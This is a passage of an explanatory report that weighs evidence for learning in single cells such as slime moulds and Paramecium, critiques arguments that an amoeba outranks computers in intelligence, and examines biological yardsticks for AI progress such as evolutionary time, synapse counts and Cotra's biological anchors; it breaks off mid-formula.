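In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let pieces of slime mould spread and merge into a single organism that filled a small maze, then put food at both ends. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* reports that the organism withdrew from the dead ends and detours, leaving one thick tube between the two pieces of food.

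Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* says that the slime mould chose the shortest of four possible routes every time. Nakagaki's result was a little weaker. The route divided in two places. At one, the organism always used the branch that made the route about 22% shorter. At the other, where the difference was only about 2%, it used the two branches about equally often.

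A physical process can explain this without the organism comparing whole routes. Suppose two equally wide tubes connect the same pieces of food, one 10 cm long and the other 12 cm. The same pressure drives 20% more fluid through the shorter tube. Flow rises with the fourth power of a tube's width, so a tube that is 10% wider carries about 46% more fluid. If tubes with more flow grow thicker, the difference increases quickly, and the longer tube eventually shrinks away.

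The slime mould already filled every route through the maze when the food arrived, and it then withdrew from the ones it did not need. The experiment therefore shows that the organism can reduce a network to a short path. A person solving a maze on paper does something different, because they work out a route without occupying it.

In 2010 Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and others laid out 36 pieces of food in the positions of cities around Tokyo and placed a slime mould where Tokyo would be. It spread out, found the food and then reduced its growth to a network of tubes. The slime mould's networks and the region's railways were both about 1.8 times as long as the shortest possible network joining all the points, and they offered similarly direct connections. The railways were more robust, since a single random break would have cut off part of the rail network in about 4% of cases, compared with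 14% to 20% for the slime mould's networks.

Much of the resemblance comes from the layout the researchers chose. Any network that joins the same 36 points with little total length and a few spare connections will look something like the railways. The slime mould also had no information about passengers or costs. The rule that thickens busy tubes and shrinks idle ones is again enough to produce similar networks, as Tero's team showed on a computer.

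In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues tested slime moulds for something closer to memory. They exposed the organisms to three spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals, and the moulds moved more slowly during each one. When a fourth spell would have been due, many slowed down again, although conditions had stayed favourable. The effect faded after a few missed spells, but a single new cold spell could later bring it back.

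Saigusa's team described this as anticipation. They observed the organism slowing down at the right time, which does not require it to represent the future. In the mechanism they proposed, the cell contains many chemical processes that repeat with different periods. Regular cold spells synchronize the processes with a matching period, and these stay synchronized for a few cycles after the cold spells stop. A later cold spell can synchronize them again. Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about a different organism in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, and the same kind of mechanism might explain that organism's behavior.

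*Physarum* also habituates. Audrey Dussutour, a biologist at France's National Center for Scientific Research, put oatmeal at the far end of a bridge lined with caffeine, which slime moulds normally avoid. They hesitated for days before crossing but soon lost their aversion, and Scientific American reports that the habituation lasted through a year of dormancy. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* says that a slime mould can pass such a change to another by fusing with it. The cell may absorb some of the unpleasant substance and become less sensitive to it. Fusion would then transfer some of that substance, so the change could spread without any transfer of memory.

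### Whether single cells learn associations

In associative learning, an organism learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had regularly come before food. Anyone who claims to have found this in a cell has to rule out two simpler explanations. A strong stimulus can make an organism more responsive to everything for a while, which psychologists call sensitisation. Training can also leave something in the water that the cell then reacts to. In a good control, other cells receive the same two stimuli at unrelated times. If the response depends on learning that one stimulus predicts the other, those cells should not develop it.

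The psychologist Beatrice Gelber ran the best-known experiments in the 1950s, with *Paramecium aurelia*, a swimming cell that eats bacteria. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, describe her procedure:

1. She lowered a clean platinum wire into a dish of cells and counted how many clung to it.
2. She lowered the wire repeatedly, and coated it with bacteria every third time.
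3. She lowered a clean wire again and repeated the count.

More cells clung to the clean wire after the training than before. Untrained cells and cells that had encountered only clean wires showed no such increase. When Gelber spread the training out, the effect lasted at least three hours, and in later work up to twelve.

Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the coated wire left bacteria in the water, so cells would gather there to feed even if they had learned nothing about the wire. He found many bacteria near the wire after training and few farther away. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the water between trials, and that food together with the wire drew more cells than food alone. She also pointed out that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had.

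Katz and Deterline reproduced Gelber's main result, but the effect disappeared when they stirred the water vigorously before the final test. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"*, a sceptical review, presents this as support for Jensen. Gershman and colleagues suggest instead that stirring spread the bacteria, so that the wire no longer predicted food. Animals stop responding to a signal when food becomes equally common without it. Gershman's group also notes that Katz and Deterline counted cells near the wire, whereas Gelber counted those attached to it.

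Their main reply is the weaker part of this defence, because animals usually need repeated experience to learn that a signal has become useless, and Katz and Deterline stirred only once, just before the test. Leftover bacteria explain the disappearance more simply, although rough handling could also have disturbed the cells. Moving trained cells to fresh water before lowering a clean wire would be a clearer test. Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated associative learning, but her results, though compatible with that conclusion, do not establish it.

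In 1979 Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid ran a better-controlled experiment on *Paramecium*, training cells to avoid a vibration by following it with an electric shock. Control cells, which received vibrations and shocks at unrelated times, did not learn the response. Sensitisation and any chemical change that the shocks caused in the water should have affected both groups. This is stronger evidence than Gelber's, but other studies with shock or heat gave inconsistent results.

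In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019), De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues studied *Amoeba proteus*, which normally crawls towards the negative side of an electric field. They applied a field and placed an amoeba-attracting chemical on its positive side. When they later applied the field alone, conditioned cells kept moving towards the positive side for 44 minutes on average. A related species behaved similarly.

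De la Fuente and colleagues interpret the cells' lasting change of direction as an association between the field and the chemical. But the combined treatment may instead have altered the machinery that determines which end of the cell leads. The cell would then move differently for a while without having learned that the field predicts anything.

The newest claim concerns *Stentor coeruleus* and comes from a 2026 preprint by Samuel Gershman's group at Harvard. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when the first reports appeared. The experimenters gave the cells a weak tap, which makes few of them contract, then a strong tap one second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over the first ten pairs, the chance that a cell would contract at the weak tap rose and then fell, according to Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*. The chance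 did not rise in this way when the cells received only weak taps.

The comparison with weak taps alone shows that the strong taps affected the response, but not that the cells associated the weak taps with the strong ones. Every weak tap after the first also came 44 seconds after a strong one. If a strong tap makes a cell more responsive for a minute or so, the response to weak taps would rise without any association, and habituation could explain the later fall. Giving strong taps at times unrelated to the weak ones would help distinguish association from this alternative.

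In Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, Gershman called earlier evidence for associative learning in other single-celled organisms "controversial", although his own 2021 review had defended Gelber's evidence. The field is small, and the same people often appear on several papers; Jeremy Gunawardena, for instance, co-wrote both that review and the study that vindicated Jennings. Independent groups would need to repeat the main experiments before associative learning in cells could be considered established. Researchers also disagree about the right tests. Organisers of a November 2026 workshop announced on McGivernLab's *Events* page wrote that it "remains unresolved" whether methods designed for animals can simply be applied to microorganisms.

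### What no single cell has been shown to do

Nobody has firmly established that a single cell can learn from the consequences of its own actions. In a 1940 experiment, *Paramecium* cells seemed to do so when they got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downwards. Hinkle and Wood tested the idea in 1994 with *Stentor* and put the exit at the top. The cells still swam downwards more often as the trials went on, even though this didn't help them escape, so the change did not depend on what had worked.

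The claims about association, even if all correct, concern one signal and one event, such as a vibration and a shock. Many animals can build on such associations. A dog that has learned that a bell predicts food can then learn that a light predicts the bell, and may salivate at the light although food has never directly followed it. No one has established a comparable result for a cell, and Gershman and colleagues consider it an open question whether cells learn in as sophisticated a way as animals.

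There is also no good evidence that a cell can compare possible actions before trying any of them. The slime mould's maze experiment is not such evidence, because the organism had already grown along all the routes. No one has shown that a cell can apply what it learns in one kind of task to another kind, either. When a *Stentor* stops contracting when tapped, that change does not help it with a maze or a new food.

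The experimenters also chose tasks that suited the organism. Even without training, slime moulds grow towards food and thin out their tubes, and *Stentor* contracts. None of these experiments tested the same cell on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, as a test of general intelligence would require.

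## The claim that an amoeba is more intelligent than a computer

Some philosophers and biologists consider a single cell more intelligent than any computer, even though it can do little that would seem clever in a person. They base this less on how well a cell performs than on the fact that it keeps itself alive and doesn't need anyone to tell it what to pursue.

### Three versions of the argument

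In *Artificial general intelligence* (2008), Leslie Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Stirling, asked whether a paramecium has general intelligence. The cell has no nervous system, but paramecia have survived in fresh water for many millions of years. For Smith, general intelligence is about surviving and thriving in a complex, changing environment. If coping with such an environment is enough, he says, even single-celled animals have it, though he accepts that observers may disagree about the paramecium. He also wants engineers to build machines on the same principles, so he does not think that cells have something no machine could have.

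The philosopher Alva Noë wrote in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence* (2014) that an amoeba has "an intelligence, an autonomy, an originality" far beyond the most powerful computers. He compared IBM's Watson, which had beaten people at the quiz show Jeopardy!, to a clock, which keeps time without knowing what time it is. In his view, Watson answered no questions, because people were using it to play. An amoeba seeks food, makes itself and turns its surroundings into a place where some things are good for it. Noë admits that single cells "are not very bright", but Gizmodo's headline, *Amoebas Are Still More Intelligent Than Our Most Powerful Computers*, leaves this out. Newer systems have not changed his mind, and he says in *Rage against the machine* that computers "don't actually do anything".

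The most detailed version comes from Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They argue that no system built from algorithms can have general intelligence, and they start from the way organisms maintain themselves. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a cell does this:

1. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA.
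2. The proteins fold into their working shapes, which they can do only under the right chemical conditions.
3. The cell's membrane maintains those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. The membrane itself consists of fats and folded proteins.

Each process depends on the others, and together they keep rebuilding the machinery that carries them out. On this account, the cell's basic goal is to stay alive, which makes food good for it and poison bad. Having a goal in this sense requires no thought. Roli and colleagues say that a cell can "choose" between actions without awareness or even cognition.

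The shared argument has four premises:

- A cell maintains itself.
- Its goals arise from the need to do so.
- General intelligence requires goals that arise in this way.
- A computer does not maintain itself, and people supply its goals.

It follows that a computer has no general intelligence, while a cell meets at least one of the requirements. Noë's ranking needs a stronger premise, that goals of this kind are necessary for any intelligence at all. On that premise, a computer has no intelligence, so an amoeba with any intelligence at all has more, whatever else either of them can do. This all-or-nothing ranking fits poorly with an earlier remark by Noë, quoted in *AI as applied philosophy* (2011), that no experiment could settle whether an ant is smart, because intelligence is a matter of degree and of interpretation.

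### Whether AI agents maintain themselves and have goals

The premise about maintenance is true of today's AI agents. People supply the electricity, replace faulty chips and keep the data centre cool. An agent can notice that its program has crashed and fix the code, but it does not make the parts it runs on. Jaeger grants that a program can imitate self-production, as simple grid simulations did decades ago, but notes that nobody builds language models on that principle.

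It is harder to see why self-maintenance should matter for intelligence. A person with kidney failure depends on a machine to clean their blood, but reasons as well as before. Jaeger could reply that the patient's cells still maintain themselves, which is true, but does not explain what this contributes to the patient's reasoning.

Jaeger also says that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. People do set the overall goals of current agents, but the agents choose many of the smaller goals themselves. In Mollick's trials, Claude Fable 5.2 chose which business to plan and which research question to study. Jaeger would say that a person still supplied the purpose. But a cell's purposes also have a source outside the cell. A bacterium values a nutrient because it inherited receptors for it, which helped its ancestors survive. KERA News' *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*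 (2017) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that Darwin showed how blind natural selection can produce the appearance of purpose. Training shapes a model's behaviour in a comparable way.

A remaining difference is that a bacterium dies if it fails to feed, whereas a model loses nothing if it fails at its task. The bacterium therefore has a stake in the outcome, but having a stake is not the same as having an ability. An engineer whose employer chooses every project is no less intelligent for that. People also choose goals that do not help them survive, such as proving a theorem.

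Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Jaeger adopts seven characteristics of general intelligence from Roitblat, another writer on AI, including setting and adjusting one's own goals. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis Ciure and Levin, 2025) quotes the biologist Pamela Lyon's definition of cognition, which refers to an organism's "existential needs", such as survival and reproduction. That definition is useful for studying cells, but a machine without such needs fails it regardless of what the machine can do, so the failure is not evidence of a missing ability.

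### Finding new uses for things

Roli and colleagues do have an argument that goals of one's own affect performance. It concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with particular abilities and goals. A step, for example, allows a person to climb. An engine block is meant to power a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight, the chassis of a tractor or a tool for cracking coconuts. From such examples they reason as follows:

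1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on who is using it, for what purpose and with what else to hand.
2. One use does not follow from another. Someone who knows that an engine block holds down paper cannot deduce that it cracks coconuts.
3. A program can work only with the kinds of objects and properties that its designers or its training data have defined.
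4. A program therefore cannot discover a truly new use. An organism can, because its goals make some properties of the object matter to it.

To show that a body would not help, they imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. While moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it could not tell that this discovery is progress and that pushing the block to the left is not.

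This robot starts with almost no knowledge. Roli and colleagues wrote before today's agents existed. A language model has learned about hard edges and brittle shells from a great deal of text, so it does not need a chance collision to discover that one can break the other. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), a survey of robotics research, treats affordances as something robots can and should learn for themselves by building an internal model that predicts the effects of their actions.

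Recent agents have also done things that look like what step 4 rules out. Fable 5.2 turned Mollick's keyboard into a games console, apparently without published instructions. GPT-6 Astra worked out what the objects in unfamiliar games were for and invented its own notation to plan its moves. Jaeger includes creating new representations among the things algorithms cannot do.

Roli and colleagues could reply that these discoveries were already implicit in the training data or the rules of the game. They argue similarly that a deep learning program finds only patterns in variables that somebody else has defined. But if every use a program finds counts as implicit in what it was given, no discovery could refute step 3. The same reasoning would apply to people. A human eye has a fixed number of receptors, each with a limited range of responses, so everything a person will ever see belongs to a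 set of possibilities that was there from the start.

A set of possibilities fixed in advance can be so large that being confined to it is hardly a limit. The grids of ARC-AGI-3 have 4,096 cells and 16 colours, which allows 16^4,096, or about 10^4,932, possible pictures. The designers fixed the format, but they could not have listed all the pictures or what each might mean to a player.

Roli and colleagues also use the example of mathematical insight. Andrew Wiles compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch, and they say that finding the switch is not an algorithmic process. Since their paper was published, language models have solved some of the open problems left by Paul Erdős. So either an algorithm can have such insights, or it can prove new theorems without them.

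Even if the argument is sound, its practical effect may be small. Roli and colleagues compare their limit to Kurt Gödel's discovery that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They add that mathematicians rarely run into such statements. A system with a similarly rare weakness could still match people at almost everything.

The argument also gives little support to the claim about the amoeba. Roli and colleagues' examples of animals improvising with objects are people, chimpanzees and Caledonian crows. They say of this ability that bacteria "must have it too", in a much more limited form, because evolution had to build on something. They infer this from the history of life rather than from an experiment.

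### Whether intelligence needs randomness

Smith looks for the difference between cells and computers at the molecular level. A digital circuit always gives the same result for the same data, but a cell does not. A paramecium can take in a particle of food only after a molecule on the particle meets a receptor on the cell in the right position. Random jostling by the water may separate them first, so the cell may take in one particle and miss an identical one. Smith argues that this variation is the basis of adaptation. An organism responds in different ways to nearly identical events, and the responses that turn out well become more likely.

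Language models already produce varied responses. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the results vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the effect for just three possible continuations.

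| Temperature | Continuation A | Continuation B | Continuation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Computers usually get their random numbers from a calculation that gives the same numbers whenever it starts from the same point. A developer could use a physical source of noise instead, but this would not improve the model's performance unless an opponent had been predicting the calculated numbers. Smith himself asks whether adding noise would be enough, and answers that the critical issue seems to be the ability to select among behaviours and reward the best ones.

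Developers use this method in training but stop when they release the model with fixed parameters. An agent can still try several approaches to a task and continue with the one that works, but that success does not change what the model does in later conversations. A deployed model therefore has the randomness Smith describes but not the lasting selection that should follow it.

Smith's second suggestion is that levels of organization affect one another in living things. A programmer can ignore what individual transistors do, whereas in a brain a chemical released at one connection can leak to another. Adrian Thompson engineered something similar by configuring a chip with a process modelled on evolution. The resulting design used interference between parts that should have been independent. Smith concedes that it is less clear how such links contribute to general intelligence.

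Jaeger gives more weight to the mixing of levels in a cell, where the genetic code directs the production of the machinery that reads it. He argues that any computer simulation of such a system must be incomplete. That may be so, but the difficulty is in simulating chemistry. It doesn't show that a cell is more intelligent than a computer, any more than our inability to simulate a hurricane exactly shows that a hurricane is.

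### Cells and AI models as predictors

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, starts from the same biology and reaches the opposite conclusion. Antikythera's *Preface* to his book *What Is Intelligence?* defines intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future. He concludes that every organism is intelligent to some degree and that large AI models "really are intelligent". The interview *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025) quotes him as saying that he is not even sure life and intelligence are different.

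In Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of the book, he explains the idea using a bacterium. The bacterium detects nutrient molecules one at a time, as they happen to hit its receptors. By averaging the hits over a short period, it estimates how likely the next one is, much as a baseball player's batting record suggests how often he will succeed in future. The averaging also removes much of the randomness on which Smith's argument depends.

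To stay alive, the bacterium has to connect this estimate with its own condition and its own actions. Agüera y Arcas summarizes what it needs as a joint probability distribution, P(X, H, O), which gives the probability of every combination of three things:

- X is what the cell detects outside, such as rising or falling food.
- H is its hidden internal state, such as how much energy it has left.
- O is its output, such as swimming on or tumbling.

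Here is an invented example for a bacterium that is low on energy, so that H stays the same throughout.

| | Swims on | Tumbles |
|---|---|---|
| Food is rising | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Food is falling | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When food is rising, the probability that the cell keeps swimming is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.04), or 90%. When food is falling, it is 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 50%. The cell in effect draws its next action from these probabilities, and the action changes what it detects next. A language model similarly draws its next word from probabilities that depend on the text so far, including the words it has already produced.

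The bacterium gets its probabilities from evolution. Agüera y Arcas illustrates this with a simulation in which each artificial bacterium has a "genome" that determines when it runs and when it tumbles. Bacteria gain energy under a moving light and lose it elsewhere. They die when their energy runs out and divide when they have enough. After many generations, the only bacteria left are good at staying in the light, although nobody rewarded any individual for doing so. Roli and colleagues object that creatures in such simulations can never find a food source that the programmer did not put there. That is a fair criticism of a small artificial world, but it applies less to an agent that can search the internet or operate a keyboard.

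In this account, a bacterium resembles a model with frozen parameters, because its ancestors did most of the learning. Apart from modest changes such as habituation, the individual uses what it inherited. Agüera y Arcas also distinguishes a model from an agent. A model is an inert list of parameters, and it becomes part of an agent only when something runs it in a loop, so that its outputs affect its later inputs.

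His definition is very broad, however. He acknowledges in a note that his sense of "purposive", or even "alive", includes thermostats and cruise missiles. A table like the one above would also work for a thermostat, with the room's temperature as X and the heating as O. The fact that a cell and a language model both predict is therefore little evidence of how intelligent either is. The definition also suits a cell better than a chatbot, which mostly predicts text and has no energy reserve to protect.

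Jaeger agrees with Agüera y Arcas that even the simplest organism predicts, and describes bacteria as anticipatory systems. They disagree about whether prediction amounts to intelligence in a system with no existence of its own to preserve, and more experiments on cells would not resolve that disagreement.

Agüera y Arcas bases his claim that current models have general intelligence on their performance. In an interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, he says that they are uneven but better than he is at many things, and that he finds it confusing when colleagues deny that they have general intelligence. He also says that they still lack long-term memory, which a longer context does not replace. His argument from performance is close to Chen and colleagues', and it does not depend on research on bacteria.

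### A cell and a leading AI model on one scale

Smith's definition gives credit for survival, which is a poor guide to intelligence. Philosophy Now's *The Astrobiological Cat* reports the biologist Ernst Mayr's argument that evolution favours the stupid over the smart. Bacteria have survived many kinds of planetary catastrophe, and Mayr thought human intelligence made it harder for us to last as long. General intelligence also requires breadth, but a cell copes only with the conditions its ancestors lived in. For example, a paramecium's way of life works in fresh water but not in a dry dish.

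Legg and Hutter's formula measures breadth by adding up an agent's rewards in many environments, with more weight for simpler ones. To score a cell, an experimenter would have to translate each environment into something the cell can detect, for example by releasing a nutrient as the reward for swimming one way. Suppose the cell follows a generous simplification of the bacterium's rule, repeating any action that was rewarded and otherwise choosing at random. The table uses the three invented environments from the start of the report. Suppose also that the AI model masters both button games and is mediocre at chess. The table leaves out the few moves needed to discover which actions are rewarded.

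| Environment | Weight | Share of reward, cell | Share of reward, AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 1/4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Switching pays | 1/8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Chess | 1/1,024 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.29** | **0.38** |

When switching is rewarded, the cell does worse than random pressing, which would be rewarded half the time. After each reward, the cell repeats its action and gets nothing. It then chooses at random until it happens to switch, so it gets one reward every three presses on average.

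The totals are close only because two very simple games receive almost all the weight. In most other environments, such as reading a contract or repairing a program, the cell would earn nothing, and the AI model would usually earn something. Over the full range of environments, the model would almost certainly score higher.

Noë and Roli would have no reason to accept this result, because the formula leaves out what they value in a cell. In the formula, the agent's rewards come from the environment, so the agent never determines what is good for it. Agüera y Arcas points out that nothing outside a bacterium scores its behavior in this way, and that the only penalty in evolution is death. The formula's agent also cannot die or run out of energy, has no parts to repair, and uses no resources to compute.

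The formula does give credit for learning, since an agent that learns earns more reward later on. The AI model would therefore lose points in very long environments, once its record of events no longer fitted into its context.

### Why the comparison gives no distance to AGI

Unlike current models, cells maintain themselves and have goals tied to their own needs, and at least some cells keep what they learn as they go on living. Of these traits, lasting learning matters most for general intelligence because many jobs depend on it.

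A machine could match a cell's learning without getting much closer to AGI. A short program could habituate by storing the strength of its response as a number and reducing it by a tenth after every tap. It could also save that number and resume the next day. The hard problem for AI is to keep adding skills and knowledge to a large network without damaging what it has already learned, and nothing in the experiments on single cells suggests how to do that.

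Self-maintenance is even less of a step towards AGI. A robot that recharged itself and replaced its worn parts would be more self-sufficient than any language model, but it might be able to do nothing else. A system could also do everything an adult can do at a computer while people powered it and assigned its work. Roli and colleagues warn that an AGI that chose its own goals would not share human interests and might be impossible to control, which they think would defeat the purpose of building it. Developers may therefore have good reason not to build systems that choose their own goals.

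Estimating the distance between an AI model and human intelligence would require a scale that ranks a cell, the model and a human adult. On a scale of breadth, the model ranks far above the cell. On a scale of self-maintenance, the cell ranks above the model but level with the adult, since both keep themselves alive. Self-maintenance therefore cannot be used to measure that distance, because it does not distinguish an amoeba from a person.

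## Measuring the gap by brain size and evolutionary time

Other comparisons with living things measure the distance between present AI and human intelligence numerically. Some use the number of years that evolution took, and others use the number of connections in a brain or the amount of arithmetic it performs. All of them rest on the assumption that what intelligence required in nature is a guide to what engineers will need.

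### From an amoeba to a T. rex

In September 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience in London that AI was like an amoeba, and that with AI "the amoeba could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years". Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, quotes him as saying that evolution needed hundreds of thousands of years for the same change. It actually needed more than three billion, counting from the first single cells, so he was wrong by a factor of thousands. (Today's amoebas are also distant relatives of the dinosaurs, not their ancestors.)

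The correct figure makes the contrast in speed even greater, and speed was Harari's point, because he feared that people would have no time to adapt. But the remark doesn't measure intelligence. GPT-4, a leading model of the time, could already summarise a contract, which no dinosaur could do. The comparison also gives no way to tell whether GPT-6 Astra, three years later, corresponds to a fish or a reptile.

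### Brooks's argument from evolutionary time

The roboticist Rodney Brooks used the history of life more carefully. In 1990 most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols, such as "box" and "banana", according to logical rules. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that they should start with machines that sense and move in the real world, citing evolution's timetable as support. The table scales his dates to a single day that begins with the first cells and ends now.

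| Event | Brooks's date | Time of day |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion years ago | 00:00 |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion | 06:51 |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 20:14 |
| Mammals | 250 million | 22:17 |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 23:53 |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 62 seconds before midnight |
| Writing | Under 5,000 | About a tenth of a second before midnight |

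Biologists have since revised some of these dates, but the proportions are much the same. The abilities to move around, sense the surroundings and stay alive took most of evolutionary time to develop, so Brooks concluded that they are the hard part and that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be "rather simple" once a creature has them.

His own timetable weakens this argument. More than 20 of the 24 hours had passed before the first vertebrate appeared. Much of that time went into the chemistry of the cell, which engineers can skip because they build with metal and electricity. Bacteria did sense and move, but they can do so by following a rule as simple as tumbling less often when food is increasing. Brooks's toy-car robots Tom and Jerry avoided obstacles, wandered about and chased moving things, and their whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. He built them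 to show how little computation such behaviour needs.

The time evolution took is also a poor measure of difficulty, because evolution was not a search for intelligence. An ability can appear late because it rarely helps an organism to reproduce, or because it depends on many earlier changes. One could even use the same dates to argue that language is the hardest ability, since life existed for 3.5 billion years without it. Full language also seems to have evolved only once, whereas eyes evolved many times in separate lineages.

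Things that are hard to evolve can be easy to engineer. No animal has evolved wheels, but people have built carts for thousands of years. Flying animals took more than three billion years to appear, while engineers went from gliders to airliners in a few decades. Conversely, cells copy themselves every day, but nobody has built a machine that makes all its own parts from raw materials.

Because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own, Brooks rejected another reading of the timetable, in which symbols were the key invention because progress became so fast once evolution had them, and AI researchers could start there and skip the rest. Large language models later became fluent without first learning to move or see, which shows that engineers need not follow evolution's order. The models could skip the earlier stages because they learned from text written by people, who already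 had bodies and senses. They don't refute Brooks's criticism of hand-written symbol systems, because they aren't such systems and he expressly set neural networks aside.

His expectation that physical skill would be hard for machines has held up better. In November 2026 LeCun said that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The available training data is a simpler explanation for this than evolutionary time. The internet contains trillions of words for a model to learn from, but there is no similar supply of data on the forces and movements involved in picking up a cup.

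### Whether GPT-4 is the size of a honeybee's brain

People often compare a model's parameters with the brain's synapses, the connections through which one neuron influences another. The AI entrepreneur Lewis Liu makes this comparison in *Have we crossed the AI event horizon?* to argue that AGI is still far off. He puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters and the human brain at 100 to 500 trillion synapses, which makes the model about 1% of the brain's size (0.4% to 1.8% across his range). He adds that GPT-4 has roughly as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses.

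The figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 comes from leaks in 2023, and OpenAI has never published the number. The claim about the bee is wrong by much more than any likely error in that figure. A honeybee's brain has about 960,000 neurons, so it would need almost two million synapses per neuron to have 1.8 trillion. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so on Liu's own figures it has only 1,200 to 5,800 synapses per neuron.

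Liu gives no synapse count for the bee, but one can estimate it from other brains. In 2024, researchers finished mapping a fruit fly's entire brain and found about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, or roughly 360 synapses per neuron.

| If a bee's neurons have as many synapses as | Synapses per neuron | Synapses in the bee's brain | GPT-4's parameters for each bee synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
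| A fruit fly's | 360 | 0.35 billion | 5,200 |
| A person's, low estimate | 1,200 | 1.2 billion | 1,600 |
| A person's, high estimate | 5,800 | 5.6 billion | 320 |

GPT-4 therefore has hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as a bee has synapses. At the human ratio of synapses to neurons, a brain with 1.8 trillion synapses would have between 300 million and 1.5 billion neurons, a number found in mammals. This correction isn't evidence that GPT-4 is as intelligent as a mammal, because parameters and synapses are different things.

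A parameter is a single number that the software multiplies other numbers by. A synapse's effect depends on its strength, the chemicals it releases and how recently it was active, so describing one may take several numbers. Synapses also keep changing as the animal learns, as Liu himself points out, whereas a deployed model's parameters stay fixed.

In other ways, a parameter can do more than a synapse. A network can use the same parameters many times in one calculation. Some networks, for example, detect edges by applying the same few parameters to every part of a picture. A brain can't reuse a synapse across locations like this, so it needs separate connections for each part of the visual field. A language model likewise applies the same parameters to every word. Each synapse in a human brain passes on a signal only about 0.1 to 2 times a second, according to estimates cited in a 2020 report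 by Ajeya Cotra, while a model can process dozens of words a second.

Some models also use only a small part of their parameters at each step. According to the leaks, GPT-4 is one of them and routes each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. The ratio between GPT-4 and the bee therefore depends on whether we count all of GPT-4's parameters or only the active ones. Neither ratio would let us predict that GPT-4 can explain a poem or that a bee can land on a flower in the wind.

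### The biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) compares brains and AI by computation instead of by number of parts, which avoids some of these difficulties. Cotra, who then worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI explains that a model counts as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That definition depends on the model's consequences, so transformative AI isn't quite the same as AGI.

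Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. The answer depends on whether a brain's "training" means one childhood or the whole of evolution, so she used six estimates, called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
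| Neural network, short horizon | The model runs on roughly a brain's computation and learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As above, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback that takes years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes from a quarter of an hour to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes from 12 days to about 30 years | 10^37 | 20% |
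| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 operations a second, and 32 years contain about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs about 10^24 operations in that time. Her median for the anchor is 10,000 times higher. Epoch AI gives two reasons to think a direct estimate from the brain is too low. Human inventions tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and a low estimate would have made it likely that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, already used enough computation to be transformative.

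For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm. If neurons appeared 600 million years ago, or about 2 × 10^16 seconds ago, a total of 10^41 operations means that each worm performs about 5,000 a second.

The neural-network anchors, which have 65% of the weight between them, use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

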